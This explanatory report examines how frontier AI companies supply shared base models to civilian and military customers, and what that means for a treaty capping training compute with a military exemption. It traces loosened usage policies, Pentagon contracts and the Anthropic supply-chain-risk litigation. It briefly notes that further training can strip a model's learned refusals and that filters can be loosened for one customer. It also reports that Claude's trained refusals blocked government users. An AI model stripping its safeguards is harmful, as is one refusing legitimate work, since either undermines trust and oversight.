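# Frontier AI companies supplying the same base models to civilian and defense customers: what it means for a treaty with a military exemption

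## Why does it matter to a treaty that soldiers and civilians use the same AI model?

The largest AI developers sell general-purpose models, which are computer programs that can each write text, produce software, analyse documents and do many other tasks. Individuals, companies and armed forces all buy them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) notes that by mid-2025 Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Scale AI and others had said openly that they would make their products available for US national security work. Defense contracts in 2025 and 2026 then led to actual supply. Soldiers and office workers now often use closely related models.

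Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit how large a model anyone may train, but none is known to be in force. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, still treats such a limit as something for states to negotiate, and assumes for the sake of argument that NATO's members and China would sign. If states do negotiate one, some will probably want to exempt their armed forces, because existing AI laws often do. An exemption would be simple if armies trained their own models from scratch. When armies buy from the same few companies as everyone else, negotiators have to decide whether the exemption covers a shared model, and that depends on how developers make these models.

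### From base model to product

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each of its internal units acts on the next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or sound, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This stage produces the base model.

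The developer then shapes how the base model behaves through post-training. It may train the model further on examples from one field, such as radiology images (a form of fine-tuning), or reward good answers and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). The developer also teaches the model what to refuse during post-training.

The developer then builds a system around the finished weights, with a chat window or a link to other software, filters that block harmful requests and answers, and some monitoring of what customers do. A contract sets out the permitted uses. The term "safeguards" covers limits in the weights, the surrounding software and the contract. Learned refusals are in the weights, and further training can weaken or remove them. Filters are separate software that the developer can loosen for one customer, and usage rules are terms of the contract. Changing any of these safeguards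 leaves the base model unchanged.

Developing a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, staff and computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Copying it costs almost nothing, since the weights are a file. So the developer pays for the base once and builds as many products on it as possible. Analysts at SemiAnalysis write that OpenAI used a single base model, GPT-4o, for its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series. That account comes from outside OpenAI, but it is consistent with how Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of training runs, lists large models. Epoch AI does not give separate entries to variants and fine-tunes of the same base.

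The evidence on models that companies sell privately is thinner. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They thought any unreleased models these companies sold were likely either smaller than the public ones or built by training the same bases a little further. This judgement appears in a footnote and concerns commercial customers in general, but it would naturally cover a model sold to a defense ministry.

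*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper written at OpenAI on civilian and military uses of such models, gives an example of what the extra training might do. A model that learned to recognise objects in general during pre-training could be fine-tuned on satellite and sensor data to pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles. Hickey concludes that adapting a civilian model for military use could be inexpensive, because fine-tuning is so much cheaper than pre-training. US and Chinese developers have already made such adaptations. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes Defense Llama, from the US company Scale AI, and the Chinese military model ChatBIT, both of which started from Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download.

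A variant may be able to do things its base model could not, even if it took little computing to make compared with the base. Developers have been putting more computing into post-training, which has accounted for a growing share of the improvement in models since early 2025. SemiAnalysis attributes all of OpenAI's gains over 18 months to post-training, especially reinforcement learning.

### What a treaty would count

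Most proposals for an international agreement would regulate models above a certain amount of training compute, according to a review in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it is a crude measure of danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would rather set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Developers can, however, estimate training compute in advance, and inspectors can look for the thousands of expensive chips needed for a frontier training run (one of the largest of its time).

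The limit also has to apply early. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an international body to certify national AI rules. They argue that governance works best before and during training. Training takes far more computing than running the finished model, so few can do it. After training, the model is much harder to contain because it is a file that a thief or a careless employee can move over the internet.

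A treaty of this kind regulates the training run. A military exemption, the clause that excludes military, defense or national security matters from a law or treaty, usually describes something other than a training run.

### Two ways to exempt the military

Military exemptions are common, though their wording varies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found them across its sample. Its clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which excludes systems placed on the market exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

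A use-based exemption depends on what someone does with the system. The system is exempt when an army uses it to plan operations, but not when a bank uses it to answer customers. A development-based exemption depends on the customer or purpose the developer trains the model for. A training run that a defense ministry orders for its own purposes is exempt, but a run for the open market is not, regardless of who later buys the product.

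A definition of civilian AI can easily slip between who builds a system and how it is used. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except what is built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as the military, which is a test of who builds it. On a page that also states this definition, they write in the main text that the line between civilian and military AI follows the "application context", which is a test of use. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, the short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, returns to the first test and excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

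They were outlining an institution, not drafting a clause, and the two tests agree anyway on a model that an army builds and keeps to itself. The tests give different answers for a commercial model that an army buys. It is civilian by the first test, because a private company built it for the market, and military by the second, at least while soldiers are using it. Hickey takes the second view, that whether a system is civilian or military depends on who uses it.

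### Model A

Suppose a hypothetical treaty caps civilian training runs at 10^26 operations and exempts "military use" without defining the phrase. A hypothetical company trains Model A with 5×10^26 operations and sells it to the public. It then trains a copy for a further 1×10^24 operations and supplies it to the armed forces as a government version.

These sizes are realistic, though a little modest by now. The largest training run in Epoch AI's public record, for xAI's Grok 4, also used about 5×10^26 operations. Developers often don't disclose the figure, so newer models may have used more. Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the imaginary cap is roughly one year of growth below Model A.

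The further training for the government version takes one five-hundredth as much computing as the original run. To estimate the cost, Denain and Wu assume a chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second, runs at 15 to 35 per cent of that speed, and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, the computing for Model A's run costs between $600 million and $2.8 billion, and the further training costs between about $1 million and $6 million. If the further training were all reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently, it would still cost under $20 million.

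Even that understates the gap, because the final training run is the smaller part of the expense. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A defense ministry that insisted on its own base model would have to pay for some of that research again, or find a supplier willing to share the results.

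### The run comes before the use

When the company starts training Model A, an inspector needs to know whether the cap applies. The inspector can't tell yet under an exemption for "military use", because nobody has used the model. The company may expect to sell it to both military and civilian customers.

Inspecting the data center would not settle whether training is for military or civilian use. Hickey points out that the same chips, algorithms and data can serve either purpose. Pre-training data is also too general to show much about the developer's intent. Fine-tuning data is better evidence, but the company starts Model A's military fine-tuning only after it has used the 5×10^26 operations.

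An inspector who waits to see who buys the model will learn of a breach only after the training run is over. A government could then fine the company or order it to stop selling, but the weights would already exist, which the cap was meant to prevent. A model that only the armed forces have in March could also go on public sale in June, and it is not obvious whether the run would then lose the exemption it seemed to have while under way.

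A development-based exemption avoids this problem because it depends on who ordered the training run and for what purpose, which are facts from the first day, even if they are sometimes disputed. Model A is a commercial project, so the cap applies and the company may not train it, which means there is no government version either. The exemption was meant to keep the armed forces supplied, but it doesn't help them unless they commission a run of their own. A state that relies on commercial models would therefore have a strong reason to press for a looser reading, under which a run counts as military if soldiers will use some of what it produces. Model A would then be exempt from the cap, as would most frontier models whose developers have a defense customer.

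This difficulty is specific to limits on training. A duty to test a model before selling it to the public, for example, applies to the sale, so it conflicts little with an exemption based on use.

Shared supply could also help a treaty. Trager and colleagues favoured regulating civilian AI first, partly because arms control tends to be slow and often fails, and partly because private firms were doing most of the leading work. In 2022, US firms invested about $47 billion in AI, against about $3 billion from the US government. Trager and colleagues also expected civilian rules to indirectly influence the safety of military AI, because much of what armies use is built on civilian technology. If the cap holds for Model A, it also limits what the armed forces can buy, but only as long as the exemption does not extend from the government version to the base model.

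A treaty could also leave out the military exemption. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers training runs by states as well as companies, and the exemptions named in its article on training are for things like safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. It is also far stricter than the imaginary treaty. It would ban new runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23, so the further training for Model A's government version would by itself be ten times the limit. The drawback is that armed forces would have to accept inspection. Any run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, after the state had given the treaty's technical body access to the training code and data. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

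## How did AI developers come to permit military use?

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all once had rules against using their AI for weapons, and OpenAI and Meta banned all military use. Google's rules were principles stating what the company would and would not build, while the other three companies had usage policies, the terms customers accept to use a product. Between January 2024 and February 2025, each company loosened its rules or made exceptions.

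### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department launched Project Maven with Google, Palantir and other technology companies. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes it as a pilot program to build software that could search vast amounts of drone footage and satellite imagery for people and objects of interest. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement, and several resigned. Google's management first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

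Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published a list of AI applications the company would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, it included weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) also quotes a pledge against surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

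The words "principal purpose" allowed many military uses. The pledge would rule out missile guidance software, but not a general-purpose model that an army uses for logistics. Google also kept working for the Defense Department while the pledge was in force. In 2022 it shared a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon.

Maven continued without Google. Toh and Ayoub write that the US military has used Maven's software to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. The Defense Department plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the pilot.

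### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

OpenAI's rule was much blunter than Google's. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version removed "military and warfare" for every customer. It told them not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

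OpenAI did not announce that it had deleted its ban on military use. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change two days later, and The Decoder published screenshots of both versions of the policy. In the change log of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the entry for the day of the change mentions clearer wording and more guidance for particular services, but not armed forces.

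OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first explained the change as a matter of readability, saying the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others." He later added that some national security work fitted the company's mission. OpenAI was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The company said in a statement quoted by Army Technology that it had been unclear whether the term "military" in its old policy allowed such work.

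That is a fair reason to change the rule, since the old ban, read plainly, would have covered the DARPA project. But OpenAI removed the whole ban when it could have added an exception for defensive cybersecurity.

The ban on weapons stayed, and Felix said it applied to armed forces too. He would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that OpenAI had replaced a safety standard with a legal one, and that much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University, thought the narrower wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons in the strict sense. She called the distinction between the two disingenuous, because a weapon depends on the command systems around it.

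The old ban may not have worked well even while it was in force. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon. Custom chatbots on OpenAI's site suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork.

### Anthropic and Meta make exceptions for chosen governments

Anthropic kept its general rules but allowed itself to waive them. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June of that year, let the company sign contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". It could do so only if it judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. Other customers could not use its model, Claude, to design or produce weapons, or for "battlefield management applications".

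The same month, Anthropic offered two Claude models to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud and described the first exceptions to its usage rules. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns. They could also use it to warn of possible military activity, which Anthropic said might give diplomats time to prevent it. The bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade in Anthropic's scheme for rating how dangerous a model could be.

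Outsiders cannot tell from the public policy what military uses a given contract allows. US forces reportedly used Claude in the attack on Venezuela in which they captured Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic and the Defense Department then had a dispute over the limits of military use. The June 2024 exceptions covered intelligence analysis. Anthropic's published rules don't show whether the military used Claude only for that or Anthropic had since agreed to more.

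Meta's licence for Llama forbade military and warfare uses, but anyone could download the model, so Meta had little control over how it was used, and the ban did not stop the makers of ChatBIT. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defense and national security agencies and their contractors, which it soon extended to a few close allies. Meta argued that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. The ban still applied to everyone else. In September 2025 Meta extended the exception to more allied governments in Europe and Asia.

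### Google drops its pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its principles, including its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, checked the old text against screenshots. Google did not limit the change to particular governments or customers. It replaced the pledges with promises of "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A weapons project could satisfy these commitments because they concern how Google carries out its work.

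Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the new principles in a blog post that described a "global competition" for AI leadership (Fortune, 2025) and said democracies should lead in developing AI. When the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a Google spokesperson referred to the post, which did not mention those promises.

The US privacy group EPIC called this a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), pointing out that Google had made the commitments in response to the outcry over Maven.

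### The protests of 2026

The next protests were about contracts. In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Defense Department's classified networks under a clause permitting "any lawful use". Anthropic had just refused such a clause. Some OpenAI employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. By 2 March OpenAI had added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

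The Intercept (2026) complained that outsiders had no proof of the limits OpenAI described. OpenAI answered in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it runs the models in its own cloud deployment and so can check that the department respects those limits, but this gives outsiders no evidence to check.

Google's employees had less success. In April, when news leaked that Google was about to accept similar terms, nearly 600 of them signed an open letter against the deal. The number later reached about a thousand, according to a Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously. The researcher worried that Google supplies general-purpose models, which nobody has trained or tested specifically for military work. Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, wrote publicly about spending two months trying to prevent the agreement. Google went ahead and told staff in a memo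 that it "proudly" works with the US military.

Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, said staff have less influence than in 2018 because layoffs have weakened them and companies hope AI will replace some engineers. She added that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Competition between suppliers probably mattered too. In 2026 Google could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already signed. It could also see the risk of refusing, since the Defense Department had ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

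### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI published principles for its national security work on 8 July 2026. According to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company first held listening sessions with staff and brought in an outside expert, David Kris. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or official oversight, but it does not rule out targeting or offensive military operations. It argues that separating offense from defense would not work, because the same operation can count as either, depending on its purpose and context.

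In February, OpenAI publicly listed "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines. Its July principles are looser: they bar weapons that choose and attack targets on their own only where "appropriate levels of human authorization" are missing, and they do not require a human decision on every action. OpenAI considers the two statements consistent.

Ordinary customers face stricter terms. OpenAI's usage policy effective 20 November 2026 bans the development, procurement and use of weapons, including conventional weapons. It also bans national security uses that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. That rule already appeared in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed in October 2025. But OpenAI may grant "specific partners" exceptions case by case. Since its principles allow for targeting and offensive operations, OpenAI could presumably exempt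 a partner from the weapons ban, which Felix said in January 2024 also applied to the military.

In an account published by Amnesty International (2026), OpenAI stressed that its policies had long prohibited automated high-stakes decisions without human review in fields like national security. Until January 2024, those policies had also prohibited military use.

Anthropic's public rules have become more detailed. The *Usage Policy* (2026), effective from 12 November, now explicitly bars customers from developing targeting or fire-control software and from arming drones. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, based partly on misuse the company had seen over the past year, including in weapons development. The clause on government contracts is identical to the June 2024 version. A government agency may therefore do whatever its contract allows,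 while a private drone maker may not use Claude to develop targeting software.

### Could a treaty borrow these rules?

If negotiators used the companies' rules to decide which models are civilian, a model could lose that status without changing. Suppose a treaty counted a model as civilian for as long as its developer's terms forbade military use. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would have stopped being civilian on 10 January 2024, when OpenAI removed its ban on military use. The model's weights stayed the same, and the training run that the treaty would have regulated had ended long before.

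The developer of Model A, the imaginary model above the treaty's cap, could escape the cap by editing the usage policy on its website if dropping the ban on military use brought its next training run under the military exemption. It would not need anyone's consent, and OpenAI's example suggests it might not announce the change.

Terms like Anthropic's would also make it hard for an inspector to classify a model by its permitted uses, because a contract may permit military uses that the public policy forbids. The inspector would have to read the contracts, some of which are likely to be secret.

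The governments that would sign the treaty are also customers, and they press AI companies for looser usage terms. According to Toh and Ayoub, the US Defense Department has insisted that it should be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". If companies' terms decided what counted as military, a government could use its purchasing to widen its own exemption without renegotiating the treaty. OpenAI says companies should not settle the most consequential of these questions alone, and it supports legislation on some of the riskiest military uses.

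## What have AI companies agreed to supply to the US military?

Most of the public record on military supply concerns the US Defense Department, which the executive branch has also called the Department of War since September 2025. In July 2025 the department hired four AI companies to build prototypes. By May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, and one of the original four was suing it.

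### Four awards for prototypes

On 14 July 2025, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for a range of military tasks. Each award was worth up to $200 million, so the companies could receive much less. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years.

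The sums are small for companies of this size. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about 25 times the ceiling on computing for research and development in 2024 alone. The department was paying developers to adapt models they trained for the market anyway, not to build new base models. CDAO called this a "commercial-first approach".

Some of these models were already in military use. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit described below, that US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and that the department had used Claude Gov, a government version, since March 2025. She also wrote that the department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company for top secret work.

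### What the companies have to deliver

The official announcements gave few details. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published by The Intercept in September 2026, gives many more. It draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The government redacted many passages before releasing the documents.

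All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses include logistics, intelligence, warfighting and automated decisions. Besides building software, the companies agreed to comment on the department's AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and send engineers and policy staff to play through simulated crises. Google also agreed to brief the department on how US adversaries use AI.

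The companies must also forecast the risks of their own upcoming models, so that the department can avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She thinks AI companies' forecasts so far contain little evidence and focus on dangers that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race.

The department may also give the companies test data for military tasks and brief them on missions and threats, partly "to inform development / release of technologies". It hoped the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The published extracts don't show whether the companies refine their base models this way or only the military variants. If they refine the base models, each company is developing a product partly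 for the armed forces and selling it to civilians too. A treaty with a development-based exemption would have to define how much military purpose exempts a training run.

Amendments later added more deliverables, whose descriptions the government blacked out, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The 400 pages therefore do not show everything the companies supply.

### GenAI.mil

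Many of the department's staff now use commercial models through GenAI.mil, a platform it launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The department counted over 1.3 million users in the first five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The platform is approved for sensitive but unclassified data. Its first model was Google's Gemini for Government. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

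The platform is mainly for office work. The department described the new ChatGPT Mil as a "familiar commercial experience", and it supports planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave travel forms as an example. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former policy adviser at the department, called the department "a world of paper" and expected AI to help fill in forms and format talking points.

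*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous official who pays for Claude at home and says it takes 20 minutes there to do work that takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the platform's missing features, such as inbox access, more than the models.

GenAI.mil is a hard case for a use-based exemption. If "military use" means any use by the armed forces, the exemption covers over a million people who use the platform mostly for ordinary paperwork. If it means combat and combat planning, then most use of the platform, such as filling in travel forms, is probably civilian, even though the user is a soldier and the supplier has a defense contract.

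### The "any lawful use" clause

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that requires an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose and bars the developer from adding its own limits.

Under this clause, the law is the only limit on how the department uses a model, and the department's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what the law allows. The clause covers both a supply clerk using the model to draft an order and a targeting cell using it to rank targets, so a treaty inspector who obtained the contract would learn almost nothing from it about what the model is for.

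### What Anthropic refused

The department and Anthropic were arguing about usage limits before the memorandum. In the fall of 2025 they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic's terms for the department were already looser than its public policy. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, in addition to foreign intelligence analysis, a use Anthropic had announced in 2024. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the remaining limits but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

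Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mostly technical reasons for the company's limits on Claude's use in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that giving up these limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

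The department held that it decides how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other vendors who had never raised them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief for the department in the later appeal, makes the practical case for this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the military depends on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

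An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports in the court record connect to the attack on Venezuela in January. Michael wrote in a memorandum that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's summary of the appeal ruling.

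Commanders need to know that software will work in the middle of an operation, but refusals trained into a model's weights are a much greater concern in that respect than the two limits in dispute, which were contract terms. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its terms technically or directly see how the department used the model. Both limits were also in place throughout the period when the department vetted and cleared Anthropic and gave it the July 2025 award.

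At the end of the 24 February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

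The armed forces did not stop using Claude at once. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command used Claude in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

### Replacing Claude on the classified networks

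Until this dispute, Claude was the only model chosen for GenAI.mil that the department also used in classified work, through the software company Palantir. OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and xAI and Google reached theirs later.

The Intercept has obtained papers for only one of these three agreements, OpenAI's. That agreement adds OpenAI engineers who will work inside the military and help staff use the system. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run US operations in each region. A section on "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out. The papers released for xAI and Google contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that their agreements lack one, because The Intercept was still waiting for the documents equivalent to OpenAI's.

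OpenAI says its signed agreement contains the red lines it announced in February. Those on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons are very close to the terms the department had just refused to accept from Anthropic. How much they restrict the department depends on how the agreement combines them with the "any lawful use" clause. They add nothing to that clause if they only forbid what is already illegal, but if they go further, the department gave OpenAI something it denied Anthropic.

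On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's grades for cloud services that hold classified data, up to top secret. The department did not tell DefenseScoop whether all eight already had permission to operate at those levels. Michael distinguished the makers of proprietary models from open-source suppliers and from infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

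By 10 September, Michael said, the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Claude and would finish by the end of the month. It had switched the Maven Smart System months before. He said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael led the department's side of the dispute and had reason to call the change a success. Still, the armed forces apparently replaced the model behind one of their most important systems within months by buying others on the market.

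They depend on that market more than on any one company. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might not have kept up with the best ones. A buyer who wants whichever commercial model is currently best has good reason to press for the loose reading of a military exemption, which would allow Model A.

### Two statutes and two rulings

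Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. A federal court in San Francisco heard the case under section 3252 of title 10, a military procurement law. Only the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can hear cases under the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in San Francisco on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the department obtains AI during a war, and thought the balance favoured the government.

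In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin sided almost entirely with Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it a hearing before punishing it, and had no basis under section 3252 for calling it a supply-chain risk. By then the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after the department had deployed it. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left its distrust of Anthropic as its only remaining argument.

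Lin did not believe the department feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic's services essential to national security only days before he declared the company a danger to it. Just after the designation, the department was still negotiating and wrote that "we are very close here". It was also discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, while the case went on. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but she struck down the wider penalties, including the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

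The department kept its blacklist of Anthropic in place under the second law. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior official reaffirmed the blacklist on 3 September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and that the administration did not entirely agree about Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product so as to, among other things, deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this definition does not require a bad motive. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse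 certain tasks, and those refusals had stopped government users more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

Anthropic answered that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company reshapes Claude's behaviour with each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions indefinitely. On the refusals, Lin's account is more favourable to Anthropic. In San Francisco, the government stressed an incident involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

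The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But according to the majority's timeline, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the department put up with that advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. The timeline is decent evidence that the refusal triggered the department's action, but it is less useful for explaining why the department didn't simply end the contract, as Amodei had offered.

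Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not decide the constitutional questions. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that the company's presumed replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

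Both rulings can stand legally because the statutes define the risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But the rulings conflict over why the department acted.

The majority's reading allows the department to treat ordinary safety training as a supply-chain risk, even if the developer meant well. If a treaty required developers to keep certain refusals in every copy of a model, a US developer could therefore lose its defense business for complying, unless the treaty or a law implementing it protected the developer.

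On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier agrees with part of this criticism, objecting that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

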